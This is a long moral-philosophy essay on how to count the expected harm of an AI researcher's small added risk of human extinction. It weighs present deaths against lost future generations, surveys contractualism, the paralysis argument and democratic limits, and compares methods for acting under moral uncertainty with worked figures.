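Accepting a small Δp but rejecting a small q can be justified because the two behave differently when many people act. If ten thousand researchers each add one in a million to the risk, together they add about 1 percent, while q stays at one in a trillion however many of them there are. This is a reply to defenders of expected value, who will object that treating the two factors differently is arbitrary because only the product Δp × q matters.

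This also weakens Wilkinson's reply to Monton. Wilkinson argues that although each of us lives only once, many people make moral decisions, so a policy of maximizing expected value should turn out well across all their decisions. That argument works best when the gambles are independent. But these gambles all depend on whether the galaxy can support 10⁵⁸ lives, so if it can't, they all lose.

A threshold for q keeps M small only for people who think a vast future is extremely unlikely. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that the probability of humanity surviving for a very long time need not be tiny, in which case the argument for protecting the future doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. Someone who thinks humanity has even a 1 percent chance of settling the galaxy can't dismiss that future as too improbable to count. To keep M small, they would need a ceiling on value or a reason to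 give future lives little weight.

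## Which valuation a contributor can be held responsible for

A couple who could easily raise a happy child decide not to have one. On the total view, the world is worse by one good life, and perhaps the couple had some reason to prefer the better world, but hardly anyone thinks their neighbors could have demanded that they have a child. When a careless driver kills a pedestrian, however, the death is bad, the driver had a strong reason to slow down, and everyone else on the road was entitled to demand it.

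An estimate of expected harm might measure how bad an outcome is, how strong a reason someone has to avoid causing it, or how much other people may demand of that person. These three measures agree for the driver but differ for the couple. The AI researcher in the running case resembles the driver in relation to the 8 billion people alive now, whom extinction would kill, but resembles the couple in relation to everyone who would have been born later. So M might be 10¹⁶ for measuring how bad extinction would be, but only 8 billion for measuring how much others may demand of the researcher.

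### Whether high stakes override everything else

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen names the two claims that this distinction separates. *Axiological longtermism* holds that in many decisions the best option is the one with the best prospects for the far future. *Deontic longtermism* holds that in many decisions people ought to choose that option. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, for example because they think that some ways of bringing about a better outcome violate people's rights, or that morality lets us care about our own lives more than an impartial observer would.

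The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill try to close this gap with what Mogensen calls the Stakes Principle. It holds that when enough value is at stake, rights and personal freedoms become insignificant in comparison, so people ought to do whatever is best. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, it is natural to think that nothing else could matter much.

Mogensen's counterexample comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Equipment in a television station has trapped a man named Jones and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we should rescue Jones no matter how many viewers miss the match.

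A defender of the principle could reply that rescuing Jones is also the better outcome, so the example shows no conflict. Mogensen answers with a chain of comparisons. It would be better to relieve a large group whose pain is slightly milder than Jones's than to relieve Jones, better still to relieve a much larger group whose pain is milder again, and so on down to viewers who are merely annoyed. If each outcome is better than the one before, then for a big enough audience the better outcome is the one where Jones suffers. Mogensen denies that a parallel chain shows we *ought* to let him suffer, because it can be true that we ought to choose A over B and B over C, but not that we ought to choose A over C.

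His argument weakens the Stakes Principle, but it doesn't show that the principle fails for extinction, where people could lose whole lives rather than football matches. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the two cases could be connected, because efforts to improve the far future typically give each possible person only a tiny chance of a large benefit, which someone might regard as a trivial benefit. But the same reasoning would dismiss the interests of people alive today. Each of them faces only a one-in-a-million chance of dying because of the researcher. If such chances count as trivial however many people face them, curing one person of a serious disease would justify the risk to 8 billion others.

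### Who could complain

The strongest reason for holding the researcher responsible only for present deaths is that later people would never exist to be victims. Ordinary accounts of harm compare how well off someone is with how well off they would otherwise have been. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) prefers to compare it with how well off they were before, as part of a broader theory. A person killed by an AI system has lost something on either account. Someone who is never conceived had no earlier condition, and it is at least doubtful that never existing is worse for them, since there is no one for it to be worse for.

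Contractualism, Scanlon's moral theory, makes such victims central. It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it, and that the grounds for rejection must concern how the principle affects individual people. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies the theory to four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two.

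We can test this with an extinction that causes neither. Suppose everyone alive freely decides to have no children, lives to a contented old age and never regrets the decision. Humanity ends, and nobody has a complaint. Many people will accept that nobody has done wrong, because otherwise some of them would seem to have had a duty to become parents.

The test is harder for contractualism if one person causes the extinction. Suppose a researcher releases a substance that makes everyone permanently infertile, and it happens that nobody minds. People could still object that the researcher interfered with their bodies without asking. But they could make the same objection if humanity continued through artificial wombs, so it has nothing to do with humanity ending. Anyone who thinks the researcher has done something much worse than interfere with people's bodies needs a reason that isn't a complaint.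 (In practice most people probably would mind, for the reasons that Scheffler gives, and their distress would then count.)

None of this excuses the researcher in the running case, because the extinction there kills everyone. However, contractualism doesn't straightforwardly produce the figure of 8,000 expected deaths either. In its usual form it compares individual complaints one at a time and doesn't add them up. Some contractualists, including Frick, judge a risk by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. With 40 years of life left, a one-in-a-million chance of death costs the average person

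10⁻⁶ × 40 years ≈ 21 minutes.

On this version of the theory, nobody could reasonably object to the research if it also gave every person something worth more than 21 minutes of life.

Contractualism is less lenient than this makes it seem, because it evaluates principles rather than single acts. A principle that permits one researcher's risk also permits the combined 1 percent risk from 10,000 of them, which shortens each living person's life expectancy by nearly five months on average. A person has much stronger grounds for rejecting the principle because of that loss than because of one researcher's risk, and doesn't need to appeal to anyone's descendants.

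### Reasons without a victim

Leaving out later generations has an implausible consequence for precautions. Suppose the researcher could install a safeguard that wouldn't prevent the catastrophe but would make sure that 800,000 people survived it and rebuilt civilization. Counting only present deaths, the safeguard is worth

10⁻⁶ × 800,000 = 0.8 expected lives.

At $5,000 per life saved, the safeguard would be a waste of money if it cost more than $4,000, even though it would eliminate the entire added risk of extinction. A researcher who refused to spend $10,000 on it because the same money could save two people from malaria would seem reckless to most people who thought about the long term. If we count even the 30 billion later births of the low-fertility scenario, the safeguard is worth 30,000 lives.

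The researcher also can't plead ignorance or distance, because the loss of later generations is a foreseeable result of killing everyone, and the researcher's own work makes it more likely. An act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. For example, many people think it is wrong to destroy the only copy of a great symphony even if nobody would miss it.

This is a good argument that the researcher has *some* reason to care about the lost future, but not that the reason grows in proportion to the number of lives. Pummer accepts that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction but denies that any of it comes from the happiness of possible people. If it did, he argues, we would have to let existing people suffer huge losses to make sure that the far future contained 10⁴⁰ happy people instead of 10²⁰. The philosopher Owen Clifton raises a different difficulty in an abstract published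 by Queen's University. Losing a utopian future seems terrible and losing a dystopian one does not, even though the dystopia could contain more total happiness.

Mogensen's paper also asks whether we have a duty to make the future happier when doing so changes who will live in it. A *Paper summary* on the Effective Altruism Forum illustrates his argument with the example of Hiroko, who can have a mildly happy child or no child and will be equally content either way. She seems free to have the child, even if it will be less happy than the average person. As in the non-identity problem, a happier future with different people in it isn't an improvement for any of them. Mogensen concludes that raising well-being in this impersonal way may be the best thing we can do and still not be obligatory.

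This suggests that, for the researcher, the missing generations could make extinction much worse without creating an equally large duty. But Hiroko is deciding whether to do some good, whereas the researcher is deciding whether to end something that would otherwise continue. If there is a duty not to cause extinction beyond the duty not to kill, it is probably closer to a duty not to destroy than to a duty to help.

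### Looking for victims in the future and the past

Some philosophers think contractualists are too quick to set aside later generations. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to Finneron-Burns's assumption, which Frick shares, that merely possible people can have no claim to exist. One way to reject it is to adopt Parfit's late suggestion that existing can be *good for* someone without being *better for* them than never existing. We can then say that a happy person has benefited from being born without having to say how well off they would have been if they had never existed.

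The step from there to a complaint is bigger. If a happy person benefits from existing, a couple who remain childless have withheld a benefit, but there is nobody they have withheld it from. A defender can say that the claims of possible people are weaker than those of existing people. That may be right, but 10¹⁶ weak claims still have an enormous total weight, unless claims of this kind can't be added together.

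In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) argues that people in the distant future have rights against us now. He imagines that we use resources for trivial benefits to ourselves instead of protecting people two thousand years from now from the worst of climate change. A generation a century from now then solves the problem, so nobody in the distant future suffers from it. Floris thinks we have still wronged those distant people, because we ignored claims that should have limited what we did.

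Floris argues that future people have moral status now as "expected persons," meaning people who are sufficiently likely to exist. He answers the objection that people who don't exist can't have rights by comparing them with the dead, who don't exist either but whose wishes we can still respect for their sake. In his view, being an expected person is less valuable than being an actual one, so future people's rights are weaker than ours, though some of their rights can still override some of ours.

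This account explains well why we shouldn't leave our descendants a ruined climate, but less clearly gives anyone a right to be born. In the climate example, there will be people in two thousand years whatever we do, and they will need somewhere to live, whereas after extinction there will be nobody with any needs. If expected persons had a claim to the existence we expect them to have, a couple who firmly planned a baby and then changed their minds would have wronged the baby, which few people believe.

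Kaczmarek and Beard look for victims of extinction among people in the past. Their "Unfinished Business Account," which *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* defends against Finneron-Burns's criticisms, concerns people who made great sacrifices that morality didn't require. If such people reasonably judged that their sacrifice would enable others to achieve some greater good, those others wrong them by failing to promote it. A soldier who died so that later generations could live in freedom might have a complaint against the generation that let humanity die out.

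Finneron-Burns questions whether this gives us a duty to prevent extinction. Still, the account has an advantage for anyone who wants to hold the researcher responsible for more than killing, because these victims really existed. But it doesn't support a multiplier of 10¹⁶, because the dead soldier's complaint depends on what the soldier gave up and hoped for. That complaint would hardly be a million times stronger if humanity could have lasted a million times longer.

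### Harm constraints and the paralysis argument

Many people believe that the moral reason not to harm someone is stronger than the reason to give someone else an equal benefit. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) claim in *The Paralysis Argument* that this belief has absurd results if we also hold people responsible for everything their acts cause in the long run.

One thought experiment involves a magical pair of dice. Rolling them earns you a dollar and is about equally likely to save someone's life or kill someone. Most people who accept the common belief think you should leave the dice alone, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing.

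MacAskill and Mogensen then argue that driving to the supermarket is much the same. The trip slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and even a tiny delay can change who is born. That child then affects later conceptions. A typical American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so roughly one driver in a hundred is involved in a fatal one. By the time the trip has changed the identities of two million drivers, it has led to about 20,000 fatal accidents and averted about as many others.

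If causing a death counts twice as heavily as preventing one, and each accident kills one person, the trip has a score of

(−2 × 20,000) + 20,000 = −20,000.

On the same scale, the researcher's 8,000 expected deaths score −16,000. If we leave aside the side effects of the researcher's own driving, buying milk would be worse than adding one in a million to the risk of human extinction. We would have to do as little as possible to avoid such harms, which is how the argument got its name.

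The paper treats this conclusion as a reason to doubt the premises and answers several attempts to avoid it. Three of these answers also matter for AI researchers.

- **Ignoring improbable harms.** Someone might say that a harm doesn't count if its probability is below some fixed threshold. But if pressing a button has a chance just below the threshold of killing one person, and you then learn that it could kill a million, you should think again.
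- **Blaming whoever acts last.** Someone might say that you haven't done harm if other people's free choices come between your act and the injury. But an arms trader should refuse to supply a brutal dictator, even though the dictator's soldiers will do the killing and a less scrupulous competitor will make the sale instead.
- **Appealing to complexity.** If pressing a button starts a baffling machine that ends by killing a person in the front row, you have killed that person, even if nobody understands how.

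A researcher can't avoid responsibility just because the danger is improbable, depends on other people's decisions or involves a system that no one understands.

A more promising reply is that perhaps nobody can object to the shopping trip, because beforehand each person is as likely to benefit from its hidden effects as to suffer from them. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with an example, based on one by the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which an ambulance is programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to get more patients to the hospital in time. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong to use it.

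The dice and the ambulance are strong examples, but they differ from shopping in an important way, because you can leave the dice in their box and the town can buy an ordinary ambulance. Staying at home instead of shopping doesn't let you choose a future without fatal accidents, since it also changes who will be born. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that sitting still normally counts as *allowing* what follows, though they are not totally confident that their argument favors immobility. In the forum discussion *Mogensen and MacAskill, The Paralysis Argument*, a commenter doubts that the constraints they attack are standard among their opponents. Unruh replies to them in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), and argues in her thesis that the distinction between doing and allowing harm can guide real decisions with long-term effects.

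MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution, which they accept is extraordinarily demanding, is to devote one's life to improving the far future. The intended benefit of preventing extinction is huge, so someone who works to prevent it isn't weighing a small immediate benefit against huge hidden harms. But this solution would make the loss of future generations the main consideration in everything the researcher did, even if the researcher began by rejecting that idea.

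We can hold the researcher responsible without going that far. Nobody has reason to expect the hidden effects of a shopping trip to cause more deaths than they prevent. In the running case, the added risk is foreseen, and no matching chance of saving lives offsets it. A rule against imposing foreseeable risks on people therefore applies to the researcher but not to shoppers.

### What citizens have to accept

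Even if the researcher has a powerful private reason to protect future generations, other people may not be entitled to enforce it. Shulman and Thornley argue similarly about governments. They object that a "strong longtermist policy," which treats the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss, justifies far too much.

With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10 billion lives. A policy that achieved this by sacrificing 7 billion of the people now alive would count as an improvement, provided the survivors recovered. In Shulman and Thornley's milder examples, a government might build underground colonies whose residents are permanently cut off from the world, or pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that pose even a very small risk. It would fund this by raising taxes and cutting pensions,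 medical care, parks and the arts.

Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place. Most citizens would withdraw their support, because they care only to a limited extent about whether future generations exist. Shulman and Thornley also think longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and should commit themselves to policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

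Their proposal doesn't set the value of the future at zero. Cost-benefit analysis can include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice, for example, has counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each for the sake of humanity's long-term survival, the government could spend

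330 million × $5 = $1.65 billion

a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization. Longtermists are free to persuade people to give more. The public multiplier would then rise with citizens' own concern for the future and not with the number of stars.

Toby Ord disagrees that longtermism leads to extreme sacrifices. He points out that most people think everyone matters equally regardless of race or birthplace, yet nobody concludes that a government may demand vast sacrifices from its citizens for the sake of foreigners. Someone can likewise believe that people matter equally regardless of when they live, and still accept limits on what anyone must give up and especially on what anyone may force others to give up. Moral uncertainty, respect for other people's values and attention to what is feasible could also keep policies moderate.

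Shulman and Thornley reply that they are criticizing the best-known longtermist argument, which multiplies an enormous expected population by the value of good lives. They agree that other longtermist arguments avoid the problem, but think those arguments, like Ord's appeal to past generations, are of little use for setting budgets.

Ord seems right about the philosophy. A theory can put the loss from extinction at 10¹⁶ lives and still limit what governments may impose, because how bad an outcome is and what people may demand to prevent it are different questions. But accepting this also means conceding most of what Shulman and Thornley need, because the 10¹⁶ figure no longer determines the policy once those limits are in place.

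The argument applies only partly to a single employee. Governments tax and punish people who disagree with them, so they should have reasons that those people can accept. A researcher who quits out of concern for future generations bears most of the burden personally and needs nobody's agreement. Researchers can therefore use a larger M to judge their own work without contradicting the public argument.

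It does limit what others can demand of them. A regulator who wants to ban the research shouldn't rely on 10³⁶ possible inhabitants of the Milky Way, since many citizens reject that premise. But the deaths of people alive now already justify a very strong demand. A researcher who earned $1 million a year and gave all of it to the most effective health charities would need about 40 years to save 8,000 people.

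In one respect, a researcher who imposes a risk on everyone is also more like a government than a private citizen. Shulman and Thornley worry that people might not trust longtermists with political power, because longtermists might use it to burden the living for the sake of the future. By the same reasoning, AI developers shouldn't endanger 8 billion people for the chance of a magnificent future if most of those people have never agreed that such a future is worth the danger.

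### Cosmic benefits and cosmic losses

Some people defend AI development by that very future. They can't then count only present deaths on the other side. Suppose a researcher believes that the work raises the chance of a future with 10¹⁶ lives by one in a billion, apart from its effect on extinction risk. The benefit is

10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁶ = 10 million lives.

This benefit far outweighs 8,000 expected deaths. But if human extinction would mean losing the same future, the one-in-a-million risk amounts to an expected loss of 10 billion lives, a thousand times the benefit.

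When the estimates of harm and benefit use the same M, it cancels out of the comparison. The work is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of the great future by more than it lowers it, whatever the value of M. A critic who condemns a researcher for endangering 10¹⁶ lives must also give full credit to work that makes those lives more likely.

On Thomas's theory, the good lives of future people can justify an act without requiring it. But they can justify a researcher's work only if the work increases the expected number of such lives. If it makes a long future less likely overall, the researcher can't appeal to those lives to justify it, even while treating their loss as no objection. The researcher could consistently ignore future people altogether and defend the work by its benefits to the living, as in Bostrom's model of longer lifespans.

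Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, faced this issue in November 2025, when he left the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts a double-digit probability on AI "destroying the entire future of the human species," and says Anthropic might play an important role in that. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk "on every living human." So he counts both the living and the long-term future as part of the loss.

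He also thinks that AI's medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence. This is probably true, he thinks, even for someone who is entirely selfish or cares only about the near term, because waiting at least a few years to learn more about safety would serve those goals better. The case for waiting is stronger for someone who cares about the long-term future. If he is right, developers should not go ahead now, whether we measure the harm of extinction by present deaths or by lost cosmic potential.

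The only viable justification Carlsmith sees is that someone else might build superintelligence anyway. He believes Anthropic is good for the world on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be. It can do alignment research on the most advanced models, publish evidence of dangerous behavior and support regulation, and he thinks this outweighs its part in speeding up the race. In the running case, his argument is about the sign of Δp. He hopes his work will lower the risk, and a larger M would make the job more valuable if it does and more harmful if it raises the risk instead.

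One reader of Carlsmith's essay called it "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" from someone who had concluded the opposite, and suggested that he campaign for an international treaty instead. Another answered that Carlsmith weighs the objections and the replies to them differently. The second reading is fairer, because his conclusion follows if he is right about Anthropic's overall effect. But that effect is very hard to estimate, and he acknowledges that a salary and company shares could distort his judgment.

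Jacob Coxon made the opposite decision in September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic after working on how to train AI models. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon said Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first," because they think no rival will be as responsible. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at the company, also wrote that developers keep building because they face commercial pressure and fear less responsible competitors.

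Coxon and Carlsmith both think the danger is grave. Coxon speaks of both "our lives" and "civilizational stakes," and his decision is the same whichever we put into the formula. The two men disagree about whether a careful person does more good inside such a company than outside it.

The arms trader example shows why even a correct answer to that question may not be enough to settle responsibility. A competitor would have sold the dictator the same weapons, so the trader's refusal would save nobody, and a formula that counts only the difference one person makes gives an expected harm of zero. We still blame a trader who makes the sale. Likewise, a researcher whom the company could replace immediately might add almost nothing to the risk and still share responsibility for it, whatever the value of M.

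Carlsmith recognizes this problem. He says that even if joining a harmful institution would do good overall, whether it is permissible is a separate question. His intuition is that joining is right for at least some of the people he knows who work on safety at AI companies. The comparison with the arms trader supports him to some extent, because someone who joins an arms company to make its weapons less likely to go off by accident is doing something different from selling them. The comparison does much less to justify a colleague who makes the systems more powerful and whose only defense is that somebody else would have done it.

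## Combining the valuations and reporting the result

Someone who has worked through the arguments about M may still not know which valuation is right. One response to this moral uncertainty is to treat it like uncertainty about facts: give each valuation a credence, meaning a probability that it is the correct one, and take the weighted average. Suppose an estimator gives 90 percent to present deaths, 9 percent to Earth's later generations and 1 percent to cosmic potential. Then

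0.9 × 8 × 10⁹ + 0.09 × 10¹⁴ + 0.01 × 10³⁶ ≈ 10³⁴,

and the expected harm in the running case is 10²⁸ lives. The valuation that the estimator is 90 percent sure of supplies only 7.2 billion of the 10³⁴. For the cosmic term to shrink to that size, its credence would have to fall from 1 percent to less than 10⁻²⁶. If the estimator drops it altogether, the 9 percent decides the result instead, because the average of the other two is still about 9 × 10¹².

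The 1 percent also mixes a moral question with a factual one. It might be the product of a 10 percent credence that future lives count in full and a 10 percent chance that humanity would settle the galaxy. Averaging over the chance of settlement is ordinary expected-value reasoning, but philosophers disagree about whether to average over moral theories in the same way.

### How a theory with little support can dominate

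Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017) that averaging systematically gives this kind of result in population ethics. They imagine an act that makes the present generation slightly better off but adds a small chance that no later generation will exist. A person-affecting view favors the act by a fixed amount, since it counts only the living. The average view may favor it too, but only up to a limit. The total view opposes it by an amount that grows without limit as the number of future people increases. The total view therefore determines the weighted average at any credence above zero, if the future population is large enough.

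They also check whether realistic populations are large enough. Suppose 7 billion people can cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 if each gives up 0.1 percent of their lifetime well-being. The sacrifice is equivalent to 7 million lives. If humanity would otherwise last a million years on average, with 7 billion people per century, the gain on the total view is

7 × 10⁹ × 10⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 700 million lives.

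The gain exceeds the loss by 693 million lives, which is 99 times the loss. Someone should therefore accept the sacrifice if their credence in the total view is just over 1 percent of their credence in the person-affecting view.

A rival theory can resist the total view here only if its preference for the risky act also grows without limit. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious theory meets this condition, apart from some critical-level views. A simple version of the procreation asymmetry meets it if some future lives are miserable. But if 1 percent of future lives are as bad as the others are good, the total view outweighs the asymmetry with only about a hundredth of its credence.

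Critical-level views can do more to change the result, because a small credence in one can dominate the average in either direction. Averaging over several of these views is equivalent to giving their combined credence to a single view whose critical level is the weighted average of theirs. The total view counts as one of them, with a critical level of zero. Suppose 2 percent goes to the total view and 8 percent to a view whose critical level is 1.5 times the well-being of an average future life. The combined level is 1.2 times that well-being, so 10¹⁴ future lives contribute −2 × 10¹² to M, and the researcher's added risk appears as a benefit worth 2 million lives.

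### Whether the theories share a unit

Averaging across theories makes sense only if they measure value in the same unit. Greaves and Ord compare a population of 4 people, each with a well-being of 50, to one of 16 people, each at 25. The smaller population is better by 25 units on the average view, and the larger is better by 200 on the total view. With equal credence in each view, the larger population has the higher expected value. But multiplying all the average view's numbers by a million would reverse this result without changing how outcomes rank on that view.

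The valuations in the running case are easier to compare because they all count the death of a living person as one and differ only in whom else they count. A person-affecting theorist could object that each living person matters more on their theory than on the total view, but the difference would have to be a factor of about 10²⁴ to cancel the cosmic term in the example.

Some people take results like these as a reason to reject averaging, and Greaves and Ord concede that this is not unreasonable. They also accept that a tiny credence in an absurd theory, such as one that praises setting cats on fire for fun, shouldn't control anyone's decisions. But they argue that the total view is a serious theory that deserves a credence of at least about 1 percent, so acting on it is more like insuring a house than paying a mugger who promises an astronomical reward. This is a good defense of their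 own example, which needs a credence of about 1 percent, but a weaker defense of the 10³⁴ figure, because the cosmic term would still dominate at a credence of 10⁻²⁰.

### Methods that don't average over lives

The work is harmful under every valuation in the running case, so the researcher should stop under any sensible method of combining them. The methods give different answers once the work also does some good. Suppose it would save 10,000 lives in other ways, and that a slower version with safeguards would save 2,700 lives and add only a tenth of the risk. The table gives lives saved minus expected harm.

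| Option | Added risk | Present deaths (90%) | Earth's generations (9%) | Cosmic potential (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 10⁻⁶ | +2,000 | −10⁸ | −10³⁰ |
| Continue with safeguards | 10⁻⁷ | +1,900 | −10⁷ | −10²⁹ |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The credence-weighted average says to stop, because even the version with safeguards scores about −10²⁷.

A simpler rule is to follow the theory one has the most credence in. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argue that this leads to consistent choices over time and needs no common unit. The researcher would continue unchanged and report 8,000 expected deaths. The larger valuations would not affect this verdict, even if the researcher's credence in them rose from 10 to 49 percent.

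The rule also depends on how we divide up theories, as Newberry and Ord (2021) point out in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Suppose someone gives 40 percent to a person-affecting view and 20 percent to each of three critical-level views with slightly different levels. The person-affecting view is the favorite, even though this person is 60 percent sure that later generations count. Choosing the *option* most likely to be permissible avoids this problem, because the three 20 percents add up when those views agree. But it still ignores how much is at stake according to each theory.

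Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, has since turned against the rule he defended. In his main example, you find two theories equally likely and expect a new argument to raise one of them to, say, 60 percent, but you don't know which. You will then choose between an option worth 5 on the favored theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. The rule always picks the option worth 5 on the favored theory. If a theory is true, there is a 60 percent chance that the argument will favor it, so on either theory the expected value of following the rule is

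0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

Always choosing the other option would give 4, so you know in advance that the rule commits you to a plan that is worse according to both theories.

*Normalizing* the theories means rescaling them before averaging, so that none can dominate just by using larger numbers. One version gives each theory's best option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. On present deaths, continuing unchanged scores 1, continuing with safeguards 0.95 and stopping 0. On both larger valuations the scores are 0, 0.9 and 1. The weighted scores are

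- continue unchanged: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9;
- continue with safeguards: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.945;
- stop: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

The safeguards come out ahead because they are a small burden on people alive today and remove most of the risk to later generations. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue for giving each theory the same variance instead, as the most plausible way to give theories "equal say." The safeguards also come out ahead with equal variances.

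The main defect is that adding an option nobody wants can change the verdict. Suppose the researcher could also destroy a refuge from which survivors of a disaster might rebuild civilization. This would save no one and kill no one now alive, but the expected loss would be 10¹⁰ lives on the Earth valuation and 10³² on the cosmic one. On both of these larger valuations, the other three options now score between 0.99 and 1. These valuations therefore barely count against continuing unchanged, which wins by 0.999 to 0.955. We could avoid this by normalizing over every possible option, but nobody knows how to list them all. Gustafsson adds that variance normalization, like the favorite-theory rule, can require a plan that is worse than an alternative according to every theory.

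### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom suggested a different approach in 2006, in which each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates bargain in the belief that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to compromise.

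The researcher's parliament has 90 delegates for present deaths, nine for Earth's generations and one for cosmic potential. Without a bargain, the 90 expect a 90 percent chance of continuing unchanged and a 10 percent chance of stopping, which is worth

0.9 × 2,000 = 1,800 lives

to them. Continuing with safeguards is worth 1,900. It is also much better for the other ten, whose expected loss falls by almost nine-tenths. Everyone gains from the compromise, so the parliament can agree on it.

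*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) replaces the parliament with a market, in which each theory owns a share of the person's resources and can make deals with the others. This works well for donations. Someone with these credences would spend 90 percent of a charity budget as the present-deaths valuation recommends, unless the theories could all do better by pooling their money. In a choice between separate options, each theory holds lottery tickets and can bargain before the draw. The theories agree on the option that maximizes the product of their gains compared with having no agreement, which in this example is again the version with safeguards. Multiplying all the cosmic losses by a trillion would multiply every option's product by the same amount, so it wouldn't change the result.

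If the safeguards aren't available, there is nothing to bargain over. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone has a 10 percent credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. They suggest either holding the lottery or choosing the option most likely to win it. One of the three finds the lottery plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. For the researcher, the lottery would mean a 10 percent chance of having to stop.

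| Method | With safeguards available | Only continue or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Credence-weighted average | Stop | Stop |
| Most credible theory | Continue unchanged | Continue |
| Normalized average | Continue with safeguards | Continue |
| Moral parliament | Continue with safeguards | Continue |
| Market | Continue with safeguards | Continue, or a lottery |

A parliament can give inconsistent verdicts across choices. Suppose three equally credible theories rank three projects in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so each project loses to one of the others.

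The verdict can also depend on whether choices come up together. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss an example by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt in which Jenny decides whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund homeless support or reduce extinction risk. She is split between a total utilitarian theory, on which the funding choice matters much more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing choice matters much more. If she takes the choices separately, each one is a coin toss. If she takes them together, she can make a trade between the theories by following each on the choice where it has more at stake, so she kills no one and funds work on extinction risk.

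Newberry and Ord recognize that considering all of life's choices at once would solve this problem, but that no one could do it. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose combining whatever choices a person can decide on now. This is sensible, though a researcher who plans one project at a time might reach a different verdict on the same project from one who plans a whole career.

None of these methods is clearly best, so it is fair to test the researcher's decision by checking whether several of them support it. Continuing with safeguards does better on that test than continuing unchanged. But normalization, parliaments and markets only produce decisions, and a report of expected harm needs a number of lives. Someone who has to report expected harm should therefore give a separate figure for each valuation, even after choosing a method for making the decision.

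### When the choice of valuation makes no difference

Sometimes we can reach a decision without settling M. Let H be the expected harm that would rule out the work. The added risk that reaches this limit is

Δp* = H/M.

The table uses two limits. One is a strict rule against causing even one expected death or lost life. The other is for someone whose career saves 10,000 lives by other means, and who could therefore cause up to 10,000 expected deaths or lost lives before doing more harm than good.

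| Valuation | M | Added risk that reaches 1 life | Added risk that reaches 10,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present deaths | 8 × 10⁹ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The living and 30 billion later births | 3.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Earth's generations for a million years | 10¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Cosmic potential | 10³⁶ | 10⁻³⁶ | 10⁻³² |

Under the strict rule, anyone who adds more than about 10⁻¹⁰ to the risk fails on all four valuations. The researcher in the running case exceeds the most lenient limit by a factor of 8,000, and so fails regardless of how future generations are valued.

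With 10,000 lives on the other side, the valuation matters. The researcher passes on present deaths, by 8,000 expected deaths to 10,000 lives saved, but fails on the other three. To find where the verdict changes, we can divide the other way:

M* = 10,000 / 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰.

The researcher then only has to decide whether future people together add more than 2 billion lives to the 8 billion people alive now, which is much easier than choosing between 10¹⁴ and 10³⁶. If there would be 30 billion later births, a credence of about 7 percent that they count in full is enough for the average to exceed that limit, and if there would be 10¹⁴, a credence of one in 50,000 is enough.

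The limit, M*, depends on the estimated risk. If the researcher's work added only a one in 10 million chance of extinction, M* would be 10¹¹. The work would then pass even with 30 billion later births included, but it would still fail if humanity could expect to survive another million years.

### One estimate from start to finish

Here is a complete estimate for the researcher, including the 10,000 lives saved. The probabilities and credences in steps 3 and 4 are illustrative judgments.

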